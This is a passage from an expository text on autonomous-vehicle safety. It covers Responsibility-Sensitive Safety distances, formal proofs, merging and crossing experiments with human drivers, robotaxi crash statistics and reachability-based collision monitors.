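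Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the result to a whole journey by induction. The robot sets off only when the gap is safe. Just before a gap becomes dangerous, it is still barely large enough for a proper response to succeed. The robot makes that response until the situation is safe or the robot has stopped, and it doesn't set off again while the situation is dangerous. The same argument then applies to the next danger.

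On a road with several lanes, RSS also defines a safe sideways distance. Two cars are in danger only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, and the distance that became unsafe last determines the response. If one car is closing on another in the same lane, the car behind must brake. If two cars are side by side and one drifts towards the other, the drifting car must stop moving sideways.

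### When the human is the one behind

A robot that cuts in front of a human becomes the leader, so the values of ρ, a and b in the formula describe the human, and the robot has no control over them. At 20 metres per second, the robot needs a gap of 56.5 metres for an assumed response time of 1 second, and 91 metres for 2 seconds. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that the parameters can differ between robots and human drivers, since a robot usually responds faster and can brake more effectively.

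Suppose the robot assumes a reaction time of 1 second, moves in 56.5 metres ahead of the human and then has to brake at 8 metres per second squared. The human continues at 20 metres per second for 2 seconds, then brakes at 4 metres per second squared. The robot stops after 25 metres, which leaves the human 81.5 metres to stop, but the human needs 90 and hits the robot at about 8 metres per second, or 30 kilometres per hour. Braking at 5 instead of 4 would have prevented the collision. How quickly and how hard people really brake therefore matters as much here as it does for the shield.

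The robot does control one term, its own maximum braking. If it commits to never braking harder than 5 m/s² after moving in, a human with a 2-second response time needs 76 metres behind it instead of 91, whether or not the human knows about the commitment. However, the robot can then no longer brake hard to avoid something ahead.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) permits a robot car to change lanes even if this makes a human driver slow down, provided that it leaves the calculated distance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered a stricter interpretation of care, under which the car would wait until a lane change affected nobody. They call it valid but not useful, because a car that never made others adjust would block traffic.

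The same reasoning applies in the crossing example. The human is on the main road and has priority, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that a car without priority should still be allowed to enter a junction if the other car can stop in time. Since the robot might have to stop in the junction, it can be treated as a stationary car ahead of the human. Suppose the human is 50 metres away, travelling at 15 m/s, and accelerates at 2 m/s² during the response time before braking at 4 m/s². With a response time of 1 second, the human needs 52.1 metres to stop, so the robot must wait. With a response time of 0.9 seconds, the human needs 49.6 metres, so the robot may go.

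Once the robot is in the junction at a safe distance, the human has to brake despite having priority. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car stuck in a junction after its light has turned red. A driver with a green light and enough room to stop must not hit that car. In RSS, "given, not taken" means that priority determines when the other car must hold back, but doesn't entitle anyone to cause a crash.

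### Avoiding blame and avoiding collisions

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show why no rule for a robot car can deliver the most ambitious guarantee, that the car will never be in a collision. A car in the middle lane of a motorway may have others in front, behind and on both sides, and if they close in, it has nowhere to go. It could be sure of avoiding that position only by staying parked.

A weaker guarantee is that no collision occurs if everyone complies with the rules. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this outcome "utopia". They prove it first for roads whose lanes all follow the same course, by applying the induction described above to each pair of cars separately, and then extend the definitions to junctions, unmarked areas and pedestrians. The guarantee depends on other drivers as well as the robot, so it may not apply if even one driver brakes too late.

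The third promise is that the robot is *never to blame* for a collision, because it has complied with its own duties whatever others do. A robot can meet this promise and still hit someone. For example, RSS lets a car with a green light assume that a person waiting at a red pedestrian light will stay on the pavement. If the person steps out anyway, the car must stop if it can, but it isn't responsible for hitting them if they stepped out too late for it to stop.

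RSS narrows the gap between avoiding blame and avoiding crashes by requiring the robot to do more when someone else breaks the rules. The robot predicts where the other car will go, assuming that car keeps its current acceleration, and looks for a manoeuvre that avoids a collision and leads back to a safe situation. It must carry out such a manoeuvre if one exists within its acceleration limits and does not conflict with its duties to other cars. But there may be no such manoeuvre, and the prediction may be wrong.

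Hasuo suggests that the rules could identify who is liable after an accident and so make manufacturers' legal risks clearer. But as with the shield's assumed braking rate, whoever chooses the numbers decides who gets the blame. A company that assumed human drivers respond in 0.3 seconds could let its robots cut in 34 metres ahead of them at 20 metres per second, and count the resulting crashes as the humans' fault.

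### What formal checks found

Most of the original proofs were informal or incomplete, and other researchers have since tried to state the rules precisely enough for a computer to check. In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) did this for two cars in one lane. They used KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about systems combining discrete software choices with continuous motion, to prove that the safe distances prevent collisions whether one car follows the other or the two drive towards each other.

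Strauss and Mitsch's proof for cars travelling in the same direction relies on a condition that holds at every moment. If both cars started braking, the follower at its minimum rate and the leader at its maximum, the follower would stop behind the leader. They also proved that no shorter distance is safe. With any smaller gap, the cars can collide even though both behave as permitted, because the follower may accelerate throughout its response time while the leader brakes as hard as possible. An engineer therefore can't safely shorten the 56.5 metres without changing one of the assumptions.

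They also used the verified rules to monitor simulated cars. In one test, faulty software let the car behind continue accelerating for one time step after it should have begun its proper response. The monitor raised an alarm at that step, and a proper response at that moment would have prevented the collision that followed. Cutting in involves movement both along the lane and sideways, but they left sideways movement for future work. The proofs for a single lane don't carry over directly, because a car has to stop before reversing but can change from moving left to moving right without stopping.

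RSS allows the robot time to respond to a dangerous situation, but assumes that the robot knows every car's position and speed without delay. In *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018) argue informally that cars using out-of-date observations can crash, because the safe distance includes no extra margin.

In the 56.5-metre example, suppose that the robot's sensors are half a second late. The leader starts braking at 8 m/s². The robot detects this half a second later, then takes its permitted second to respond, accelerating at 2 m/s² for the full 1.5 seconds. Braking at 4 m/s², it would need 98.4 metres in total to stop, but the leader stops 81.5 metres from the robot's starting point, so the robot hits it.

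Counting the sensor delay as part of the response time raises the safe distance to 73.4 metres, which solves the problem here because the robot never accelerates at more than 2. But RSS limits acceleration only after a situation has become dangerous, and a robot that hasn't yet detected the danger might accelerate harder. Roohi and colleagues leave open how to repair the rules in general, and whether speed and acceleration would have to be limited at all times.

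They also show that blamelessness is easier to prove than it sounds, because their definition makes a car responsible only if it broke the rules after the danger began. A car that complies is therefore never responsible. It is harder to establish whether every collision has at least one responsible party. If not, two cars could crash without either breaking a rule. Roohi and colleagues pose this as an open problem, partly because cars with delayed information may disagree about when the danger began. They also read the original text as forbidding a follower that has stopped in a dangerous situation from ever moving forward again.

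Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, examined the wording of the five rules with deontic logic, a formal system for reasoning about what agents ought to do and may do. Even the rule against hitting the car in front is ambiguous, since it could require a car to *ensure* that no such collision happens or only to refrain from actions that make one certain. Hardly any action ensures that no collision happens over a long period, so a car would constantly violate the strict version. The lenient version permits any action that leaves some chance of avoiding the crash. Huemer raises the same difficulty in his objection to absolute priorities.

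Shea-Blymyer and Abbas first write the rule "Right of way is given, not taken" as a duty to ensure that either the car does not proceed or everyone else has given way to it. If the car slides forward on a wet road, it can't satisfy the first half, so the logic leaves it with a duty to make everyone else give way. They replace this version with a duty not to proceed unless the car has been given priority. They also add a duty for the group to give priority to somebody, since otherwise all the cars could comply by waiting for ever. The logic doesn't specify who should go first.

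They considered the rules on limited visibility and on avoiding accidents too vague to formalise, so they left them out. But the 2017 paper contains a mathematical version of the duty to avoid accidents, so this criticism applies more to the wording of the rules than to the whole proposal.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's main objection concerns crashes between other cars. A robot following RSS checks its distance from each car separately and is not responsible for what those cars do to one another. If it brakes repeatedly, it could cause the driver behind to brake and be hit by a third car. They argue that RSS therefore permits the robot to facilitate the crash, because in their logic a car that deliberately fails to refrain from an action counts as doing it.

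Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues check cars in pairs for a practical reason. Each pair sets a limit on what the robot may do, and the robot can obey all the limits by following the strictest. If RSS also required a car to speed up when another approached too fast from behind, that duty could conflict with the duty to brake for the car ahead. The driver behind should also have kept a safe distance, so no crash would occur if everyone complied. The objection to checking only pairs has force on real roads, where the robot may be able to see that the driver behind hasn't kept that distance.

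### Giving cars an order of precedence

RSS doesn't guarantee that traffic will move. *Rules of the Road* (Cai, Phan-Minh and colleagues, 2020) describes a protocol that can also guarantee progress if every car follows it. The cars move across a grid in time steps. In each step, they take turns in an order based on their positions, so that a car acts before those behind it in the same group of lanes.

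A car first uses a ranked list of safety, traffic and progress goals to choose its preferred action. It collects a token each time it fails to make progress and loses them all when it moves forward. If a lane change would conflict with another car's intended action, the car with the most tokens wins, and identification numbers settle ties. A car that loses after receiving a request has to brake as hard as it can. Every car must also leave the others able to stop safely.

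The tokens determine who goes first, which collision avoidance leaves open in the game of Chicken. They also reward waiting, whereas the auction in *GamePlan* favours aggressive drivers. But the cars must report their intentions and token counts truthfully, and human drivers have no token count.

Cai and colleagues prove that the cars never collide under assumptions that include perfect communication, traffic lights at every intersection and no more than two lanes in each direction. The proof that every car reaches its destination also requires sparse traffic. If the smallest loop in the road network has M grid squares outside intersections, the whole network must have fewer than M − 1 cars. For a loop of 20 squares, that means at most 18 cars. With more cars, each car in a loop could end up waiting for the one ahead.

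They simulated three road layouts 100 times each, with more cars than the proof covers. No cars collided and none became permanently stuck. After 250 time steps, an average of 77% of cars had reached their destinations on a straight road, 36% on a small grid of city blocks and 43% on a large one. The rest were still travelling, so these figures neither confirm nor contradict a guarantee about eventual arrival. The protocol doesn't cover pedestrians or cyclists, and its proof excludes junctions without traffic lights, like the one in the crossing example.

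### Stopping where others can avoid the robot

Passive friendly safety, which Mitsch and colleagues proved for ground robots, requires much less of other road users than a shared protocol does. To stop in time and leave others room to avoid it, the robot needs only limits on their speed, reaction time and braking. It doesn't need to know their intentions or have a promise that they will follow its rules.

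A human driving at 20 metres per second who reacts after 1 second and brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs 20 + 400/8 = 70 metres to stop. With the same figures, RSS requires 81.5 metres behind a stationary car because it also allows for acceleration during the response time. Either distance can be too short if the human reacts more slowly than assumed.

The two approaches assign the duty differently. A friendly robot must leave others room even where a rule about rear-end collisions would put the blame on the driver behind. But RSS gives similar protection when a robot cuts in, because the robot must first leave the human enough room.

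### Standards and legal tests

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set the numerical limits, because those limits determine what one driver may assume about another. The engineers' association IEEE has since published a standard on these assumptions, IEEE 2846-2022. According to IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022), the standard's central requirement is a minimum set of assumptions about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users in a range of common situations. The standard covers pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles with or without human drivers.

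The assumptions are about how these road users move rather than what they want, so the standard is closer to RSS than to a game between rational drivers. Another of its stated aims is to avoid constraining the robot car unnecessarily. The standard lists what developers must consider but does not specify which numbers to use. IEEE (2024) followed it with a recommended practice, IEEE 3321-2024, on finding values for the assumptions, updating them as a situation develops and checking that they are suitable. The working group warns that complying with the practice does not guarantee the safety of the overall system. IEEE also approved an amendment to the original standard in 2025.

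Legal rules can be more specific. UN Regulation No. 157 (2020), on automated lane keeping, forbids the system from causing collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". If another car cuts in ahead, the system must avoid a collision when the time to collision, measured as the car enters the lane, is more than v/12 + 0.35 seconds, where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. This corresponds to a delay of 0.35 seconds followed by braking at 6 metres per second squared.

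If the other car is 10 metres per second slower, the threshold is 1.18 seconds, or 11.8 metres. Under RSS, with Hasuo's values and a robot travelling at 20 metres per second, the other driver would have to leave 53 metres. A driver who cuts in at 30 metres has left less than the RSS distance, but the UN rule still requires the robot to avoid the crash.

The same regulation benchmarks the robot against a "competent and careful" human driver. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 similarly requires the government's safety principles to aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". These tests set a standard for how well the robot drives, but they don't entitle it to assume that the driver behind is careful and competent. A careful driver would allow for the possibility that the driver behind is not.

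## Whether real drivers behave as the model says

People can deviate from a Nash equilibrium and still brake every time a collision threatens. An experiment on how people play Chicken may therefore give engineers little evidence about whether a driver will stop for a robot.

The accident-avoidance assumption is that drivers want to avoid a crash, anticipate it and are able to prevent it, and different evidence bears on each part. Ramming a robot on purpose is evidence against the claim about what drivers want. Someone who rolls into a stationary car at a red light almost certainly didn't want to, so that crash is a failure of anticipation. A driver who brakes at once on ice but slides anyway lacked only the ability to stop. Two drivers who stop and wait for each other at a junction are out of equilibrium, but their behaviour is consistent with the assumption. The collisions between Inala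 and colleagues' shielded robot and their 18 volunteers could have been deliberate, or due to a lack of anticipation or ability.

### Who crosses first

For *Driver-Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings Are Not in Line With the Nash Equilibrium* (2023), Kalantari, Yang and colleagues connected a driving simulator to a room with a virtual street on its walls and floor. Each of 32 drivers met one pedestrian 40 times, with the car up to seven seconds away. Half of the encounters were at zebra crossings, where British drivers must give way, and half were at unmarked places. The researchers asked the driver and the pedestrian to imagine that they were late for an important meeting but also wanted to stay safe.

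At the zebra crossings, nine of the 32 pedestrians went first every time, and the others went first whenever the car was more than about three seconds away. At the unmarked places, very few went first when the car was closest, and three never went first.

The researchers tried to predict who would go first with five models. One was a logit model, a standard statistical formula that used only the type of crossing, how many seconds away the car was and how long the pedestrian had waited. The other four were games, which combined two ways of solving the game with two sets of payoffs, one from earlier work and one that accounted for right of way.

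One solution was the equilibrium in which both players choose at random. A pedestrian with a legal right to cross should cross more often, but in this equilibrium, as in Chicken, changing the pedestrian's payoffs changes only what the driver does.

The alternative was the dual accumulator, a model from psychology in which each player thinks in steps. Players start with an even guess about what the other will do. At each step, they work out what each of their own options is worth against that guess and update a running value V for it:

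new V = γ × old V + (1 − γ) × (what the option is worth against the current guess).

They then choose each option with a probability proportional to exp(λV), which is the formula for a noisily rational driver with λ in place of β. Suppose crossing is worth 2 and waiting is worth 1 to a pedestrian who thinks the driver is equally likely to go or wait. If γ is 0.1 and λ is 1, the values after one step are 1.8 and 0.9, which gives the pedestrian a 71% probability of crossing. The driver reasons about the pedestrian in the same way and leans towards waiting, which makes crossing more attractive to the pedestrian. The calculation repeats until the probabilities hardly change.

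The accumulator with the right-of-way payoffs fitted best. Compared with the older payoffs and the random equilibrium, its typical error was 70% lower at zebra crossings and 67% lower at unmarked places. The logit model came second. At the unmarked places, the best and worst models used identical payoffs, so the difference in their errors came from the method of solving the game.

Kalantari and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect road users to follow the Nash equilibrium, but their results count only against the random equilibrium, which the slow vehicle in Soni and Fox's 2026 experiment used. Chicken also has two equilibria in which one player goes and the other yields, and every pair did this at a zebra crossing when the car was well back. The researchers also compared the models on the same trials they had used to fit them, though they penalised models with more parameters. The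 models predicted who went first, so the comparison doesn't show whether drivers who needed to brake did so in time.

### A game in which people did collide

In *A Socially Aware Reinforcement Learning Agent for The Single Track Road Problem* (Shapira and Azaria, 2021), 446 people each played one game against a computer on a grid of two rows and six columns. The upper row is a road with room for one car, and the lower row is a place to pull in, where a player can wait but not advance. The players start at opposite ends of the road and choose their moves at the same time. A player earns 30 points for reaching the other end, loses 1 point each turn, and loses 100 points for a collision, which ends the game.

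In the equilibria the researchers found, one player always advances and the other pulls in to let it pass. Most participants followed neither strategy. That alone matters little for safety, because a player who pulls in two turns too early departs from the equilibrium but is still safe.

The scores are more worrying, because they imply that about a third of the people who met one computer opponent collided with it. This opponent advanced on every turn, and a player could always avoid it by pulling in. With no collisions it would have scored about 25, for arriving in five moves. A collision left it slightly below −100, and its average score was −16.27.

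A robot that claims priority by moving first relies on people doing better than these players did. On a road they probably would, because they can watch the robot move. The players had to choose without seeing the opponent's next move, played only once, and couldn't know that this opponent never gave way. They also had only points to lose. Nobody gained by colliding, so the result looks more like a failure to anticipate the opponent than a preference for colliding.

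Shapira and Azaria also used recorded games to build a model of human players, and then computed the best strategy against it. Under the model, this strategy should have scored 14.47 against people, but it scored −5.33. A strategy that gave 13% of the weight to the computer's score and 87% to the human's averaged 15.87, and the people who faced it also scored higher than those who faced any other opponent. Their explanation is that people depart from a model mostly in ways that benefit themselves, so a strategy that already leaves them a good option suffers less when the model is wrong.

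### How drivers settle a merge

*Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2023) reports an experiment in which nine pairs of human drivers merged 110 times each. The drivers saw both cars from above on a screen and controlled only their own accelerator and brake. The cars came out of a tunnel 50 metres before their lanes joined, travelling at about 10 metres per second and on course to collide at the merge point. Neither driver had right of way. The researchers told them to keep their initial speed but prevent a collision, and made them wait 20 seconds after each collision.

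The drivers collided in 28 of the 990 merges, or 2.8%. Collisions were most common when neither car had an advantage in position or speed, with five in 90 merges. The drivers had been told to avoid a collision and had a reason to follow that instruction, so the collisions illustrate how two people who both want to avoid a crash can still fail to coordinate.

Starting positions decided most of the other merges. In five of the 11 set-ups, the same car went first every time, whoever was driving. In the researchers' statistical model, a driver who would reach the merge point 4 metres ahead of the other car, at the same speed, had about a 99% chance of going first. If that driver was also 0.8 metres per second faster, the chance fell to around 85%. It fell because a faster car due at the merge point at a given moment starts further back, and drivers tended to let the car in front go first.

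Usually both drivers acted, one speeding up while the other slowed down. Their first moves were already compatible, as if they had agreed in the tunnel on who would go first. Differences between drivers mattered mainly when the cars were closely matched. A robot may therefore have better grounds for going first when it is visibly ahead than when it relies on a guess about the other driver's character. But each participant met the same partner 110 times and may have learned that partner's habits.

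The drivers' speed graphs were straight lines joined at sharp corners. A driver picked a pedal position and kept it until something prompted a new decision. Siebinga and colleagues argue that this contradicts models in which drivers continuously adjust their controls to get the highest payoff, including models that allow for random errors. Drivers seemed to look for a plan that was good enough and keep it until it stopped working.

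This is a problem for Sadigh and colleagues' planner, which predicts a driver's best response to each small change in the robot's path. It is less of a problem for the shield, whose proof requires only a plan that is safe against what the driver anticipates. The shield also needs drivers to brake promptly when no safe plan remains. In evenly matched merges, drivers took about 1.6 seconds on average to get off the collision course, although they were watching the screen and had already seen the other car. That figure includes both the drivers' reaction time and the time the cars needed to change speed.

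### A driver who acts when the risk gets too high

The same researchers proposed a model without equilibria in *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour from input signals to decisions* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2023). Each simulated driver goes through four steps:

1. Plan a course for the next few seconds that is comfortable and close to the desired speed.
2. Watch the other car's position, speed and acceleration, and form a belief about where it could be at each moment.
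3. Estimate the risk, which is the probability that the two cars will overlap if the driver keeps to the plan.
4. Keep the plan unless the risk exceeds a personal threshold, and otherwise make a new plan that brings it down.

The driver returns to normal driving once the risk has stayed below a lower threshold for a while. Both thresholds vary with the situation, since the driver behind usually has more responsibility for avoiding a collision.

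The drivers communicate only through their cars' movements. If one driver brakes, the other's estimate of the collision risk falls and may never reach the threshold for replanning. Suppose one driver replans at a 20% risk and the other at 60%. The first will nearly always act, and the second will seem not to care. In some of the human pairs, one driver similarly made almost all the adjustments.

In 990 simulated merges, the model produced 29 collisions, compared with 28 for the human drivers. The average gap between cars at the merge point was 4.8 metres in the model and 4.5 metres for the human drivers. The researchers fitted the model's thresholds to the same 18 people and set ten other parameters by hand, so the match is less impressive than it sounds. In a few runs, a simulated driver changed plans after the other had begun to brake and then had to stop completely, which none of the human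 drivers did.

If drivers do work this way, a weaker form of the claim about preference still holds. They put avoiding a collision first once the risk passes a threshold, much like the threshold version of absolute priority. But they start to brake only when the risk feels too high, which may be well after the robot has committed to a manoeuvre. Drivers who are used to others making room may wait the longest, and a robot that relies on them to brake will also wait.

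### Why drivers fail to avoid crashes

Crash investigations suggest that drivers more often fail to notice danger than fail to care about it. Safe Home Alabama's *Traffic Safety Facts 2015* (2015) describes a national US survey in which investigators examined 5,470 crashes between 2005 and 2007. They identified a critical reason for each crash, defined as the last event in the chain that led to it. According to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, they assigned that reason to a driver in 94% of crashes, which did not mean that the driver was to blame. Recognition errors, such as inattention, distraction and failing to look properly, were the largest group, making up 41% of the reasons assigned to drivers. The rest included poor decisions, poor control of the car and drivers who were not responding at all.

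These data come from before most drivers owned a smartphone, but newer figures support the same conclusion. *Reported road casualties in Great Britain* lists ineffective observation as the most common factor for older car drivers in fatal or serious collisions in 2024. Business Motoring's *Concentration lapses play major role in many collisions, finds AA* reports that drivers hit a parked car in 19% of the crashes that the AA, a British motoring organisation, dealt with in 2025. Game theory explains little about these crashes, because a parked car makes no decisions and a driver gains nothing by hitting it.

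An older study recorded 241 people, most of them in their own cars, over about two million miles. Fleet Management Weekly's *Why The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study May Be The Most Important Ever Conducted* reports that inattention played a part in about 93% of rear-end crashes, 80% of all crashes and 65% of near-crashes. The last figure is partly reassuring, since distracted drivers evidently often recover in time. To work out from these percentages how likely a driver is to fail to brake, researchers would also need to know how often drivers were inattentive when nothing happened.

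Speeding and drink-driving are harder to classify. Driving too fast for the conditions was the second most common factor in the British data. A speeding driver may want to avoid a crash and brake as hard as possible once a robot appears, but still be unable to stop in time because they had chosen to drive fast to save time. Similarly, a drunk driver accepted the risk hours before reaching the junction. The assumption describes what drivers want at the moment of danger, and these drivers could satisfy that part of it and still crash.

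### Reaction times in the proofs

The proofs represent drivers' failures to notice as reaction time. The table compares the drivers in earlier examples with the driver American engineers traditionally assume when they design roads, who takes 2.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 3.4 metres per second squared. Road designers chose those values to cover most drivers rather than the typical one.

| Assumed driver | Reaction time (s) | Braking (m/s²) | Distance needed from 15 m/s (m) |
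|---|---|---|---|
| Shield | 0 | 3 | 37.5 |
| RSS, accelerating at 2 m/s² before braking | 1 | 4 | 52.1 |
| Passive friendly safety | 1 | 3 | 52.5 |
| American road design | 2.5 | 3.4 | 70.6 |

In the crossing example, a driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react has only 12.5 metres left when they start braking. If the robot drives on, the driver must brake at 8.9 metres per second squared, close to the limit on a dry road. If the robot stops in the junction and the driver brakes at 3.4, the car hits it at 43 kilometres per hour.

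The slowest reactions matter more here than the average. With the payoffs in the Chicken table, the robot should go only if fewer than about 0.5% of drivers fail to brake. If one driver in 200 is looking away at the wrong moment, the failure rate reaches that limit even if everyone else responds perfectly. Surprise also slows reactions, and few drivers on a main road expect a waiting car to pull out.

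### Robotaxi crash records

Driverless taxis now share the road with very large numbers of human drivers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same four cities from 2021 to 2024. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. The researchers left out motorways and used written reports to judge which Waymo crashes a reasonable person might have reported to the police, counting only those.

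The difference ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the numbers were small, Waymo's rate was slightly higher. Other companies don't publish the mileage needed to calculate their rates (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

Waymo (2026) calculates that over 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, regardless of fault, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. The company puts the reduction at 841 injury crashes, which implies that about 185 happened. Teoh and colleagues found a similar reduction in injury crashes, 81%, but noted that nearly half the Waymo cars in their sample were empty, so fewer people were there to be hurt.

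In 53 of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, the Waymo was not the striking vehicle. The table lists the main crash types, with Waymo's rate per mile for each as a share of the human drivers' rate.

| Crash type | Waymo crashes | Rate relative to human drivers (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo hit the car in front | 2 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Another car hit the Waymo from behind | 13 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
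| Side-on or at an angle | 23 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
| Sideswipe | 9 | 0.23 (0.12–0.45) |

The rear-end rows cover only crashes between two vehicles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined crashes from all American robotaxi companies that had to report them. In rear-end crashes above a minimum severity, the robotaxi struck the other vehicle about once for every eight times it was struck. Human drivers, taken together, strike and are struck equally often, because each crash has one car in each role. The comparison doesn't require mileage, so it can include companies that don't publish theirs, but it can't show how often robotaxis crash.

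Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind in 48 of them. In 24 of those rear-end crashes, the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light, and in six it was yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle. In three other crashes, a driver turned left across the Waymo's path.

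In one of the 78 crashes, an SUV cut in front of a Waymo, reversed into it, pulled forward and reversed into it again, apparently on purpose. That driver did not put avoiding a collision first. The other crashes look more like failures of anticipation or ability, although we can't tell from the reports what a driver was thinking. In one federal report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a Waymo moved off at a green light and then stopped for a pedestrian, and the driver behind ran into it. Perhaps that driver expected it to keep going. In another report on the same site, a car that had stopped behind a Waymo at a red light rolled forward into it.

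The companies write these accounts, which may affect how readers assign blame. Jang had a language model read the accounts of 26 crashes in which the robotaxi was the striking car, according to data on the point of contact. The model identified the robotaxi as the striking car in only seven of them.

A proof about one robot and one human leaves out the kind of danger involved in a crash on a motorway near San Francisco. A Waymo stopped in the right-hand lane just past an entry ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles got round it safely over more than two minutes. Then an SUV tried to do the same and collided with a pickup truck in the next lane. Neither vehicle touched the Waymo, but the pickup went through a railing and fell onto the road below.

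### Why a low crash rate is a weak test

A robot car that never needs anyone to brake can have an excellent safety record even if human drivers are bad at braking. Suppose one company's cars rely on a human driver to make room 1,000 times per million miles, and the human fails one time in 1,000. Another company's cars rely on a human ten times per million miles, and the human fails one time in ten. Both companies have one crash per million miles, but only the first has good reason to rely on human drivers.

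Jang found signs that robotaxis do much of the avoiding themselves. In crashes between vehicles on crossing paths, the robotaxi was stationary at impact in 20% of cases, compared with 0.4% for human-driven cars in the same position. When one vehicle turned into another's path, the figures were 42% and 5%. Many of the robotaxis had presumably stopped to avoid a crash before the other vehicle reached them. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, the type most like the crossing example, made up a smaller share of robotaxi crashes than of human ones. Drivers may have yielded to turning robotaxis, or the robotaxis may have waited for gaps that didn't require anyone to yield.

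The records do support the assumption in easy cases. Suppose, as a guess, that a Waymo stops with a car behind it once per mile. Then 13 crashes from behind in about 50 million miles, not counting minor bumps, means that roughly one driver in four million failed to stop. But drivers expect cars to stop at red lights, so this doesn't show how they respond when a robot pulls out. To learn that, researchers would need records of every encounter in which the human had to act, including those that ended safely, showing how quickly and how hard the driver braked.

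### Driving near a robot

People may also drive differently when they know the other car is a robot. Some participants in Scarì and colleagues' simulator study did, but people who meet robotaxis every day may have different habits.

Rear-end crashes offer an indirect check. If robotaxis often surprised the drivers behind them by braking, those drivers should hit them more often than they hit human-driven cars. Teoh and colleagues found that robotaxis were hit from behind at a 40% lower rate, although the interval in the table just includes no difference. People might leave a robotaxi more room, or the robotaxi might brake more smoothly than a human does, and we can't distinguish these explanations using the crash rate.

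To look for signs of abrupt braking, Jang compared how robotaxis and human-driven cars were moving when they were hit from behind. At impact, 52% of the robotaxis were stationary, compared with 65% of the human-driven cars. Jang sees no evidence here that the robotaxis' driving style caused the crashes. However, a car hit while braking hard is still moving, so these figures don't rule that out. Researchers could test it more directly by measuring how closely people follow the same car with and without its robotaxi markings.

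## Safety monitors that grow cautious when the driver departs from the model

A robot that always assumes drivers will brake will eventually meet one who doesn't, but if it never assumes this, it has to wait for nearly every driver. Some safety filters, which robotics researchers often call safety monitors, adjust the assumption during the encounter. They assume the worst case by default, relax that assumption while the driver behaves as a model predicts, and return to it when the driver stops doing so.

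### Working backwards from a collision

The baseline is a zero-sum game in which the robot tries to keep the two cars apart and an imagined human tries to bring them together. Solving the game gives the *backward reachable set*, the states from which the robot cannot guarantee that it will avoid a collision, given the actions allowed to the human. The set is called "backward" because the calculation starts from collisions and works back in time.

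In the crossing example, suppose the robot can no longer stop short of the human's lane and is already crossing as fast as it can. Safety then depends only on how far the human can travel before the robot is clear. In r seconds, a human who starts at 15 metres per second and accelerates at a metres per second squared travels 15r + ar²/2 metres. The state is in the backward reachable set if the human is no farther away than the distance in the table.

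| Time the robot still needs | Human may accelerate at up to 3 m/s² | Human may hold speed or slow down | Human brakes at 1.5 m/s² or harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 16.5 m | 15 m | 14.25 m |
| 2 s | 36 m | 30 m | 27 m |
| 3 s | 58.5 m | 45 m | 38.25 m |
| 4 s | 84 m | 60 m | 48 m |

When the human is 50 metres away with 4 seconds to go, the state is inside the set in the first two columns and outside it in the third. A robot that could rule out everything except braking at 1.5 or harder would be free to pull out.

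On a real road, the robot can also brake, accelerate or steer, and its best choice depends on what the human does next. The computer therefore calculates a value V(x) for every joint state x of the two cars. V is the smallest gap that results if the robot does its best to keep the cars apart and the human does their best to close in. A negative value means that the cars overlap. With ℓ(x) for the gap at this moment, the calculation starts from V₀ = ℓ and goes back one short time step after another:

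V_{k+1}(x) = the smaller of ℓ(x) and max over u_R of min over u_H of V_k(next state)

For each robot action u_R, the inner minimum finds the most harmful human action u_H. The maximum then picks the robot action whose worst outcome is least bad. The states where V is zero or less make up the backward reachable set.

The same table of values gives the robot's evasive control, which is the action that achieves the maximum. While V is well above zero, the planner can choose any action. When V gets close to zero, the robot switches to the evasive control. If the equations describe both cars correctly, V then stays above zero whatever the human does.

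### Trials with a full-scale car

Leung, Schmerling and colleagues (2019), in *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions*, calculated such a set for a research car at Stanford. They preferred it to the *forward* reachable set, which contains every place the human could get to in the next few seconds. Avoiding all those places doesn't account for the robot's ability to react later, so the robot stays off far more of the road than it needs to.

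The model uses seven numbers to describe the two cars. Even a coarse grid has about ten million combinations of these numbers, and the calculation took about 70 hours. On the road, the robot car could look up the stored values instead of repeating the calculation, and choose its controls 100 times a second. To get a guarantee with no time limit, the researchers gave the human's car the same top speed and the same steady limits on power, steering and grip as the robot car. Against a faster car, the unsafe set might keep growing as the time horizon lengthened.

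In the trials, two cars started side by side and had to swap lanes within a short distance, as cars do where motorway entries and exits overlap. The robot car was real, and the other was a simulated car that a person steered with a joystick. The average speed was about 8 metres per second. The robot's planner predicted what the human would probably do, but the person could defy the prediction by swerving blindly towards the robot.

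Leung and colleagues compared three ways of handling this:

- A tracking controller followed the planner's path and took no notice of the swerve.
- A switching controller dropped the plan near the edge of the unsafe set and took the full evasive action.
- A combined controller stayed as close to the plan as it could, using only actions that kept V from falling.

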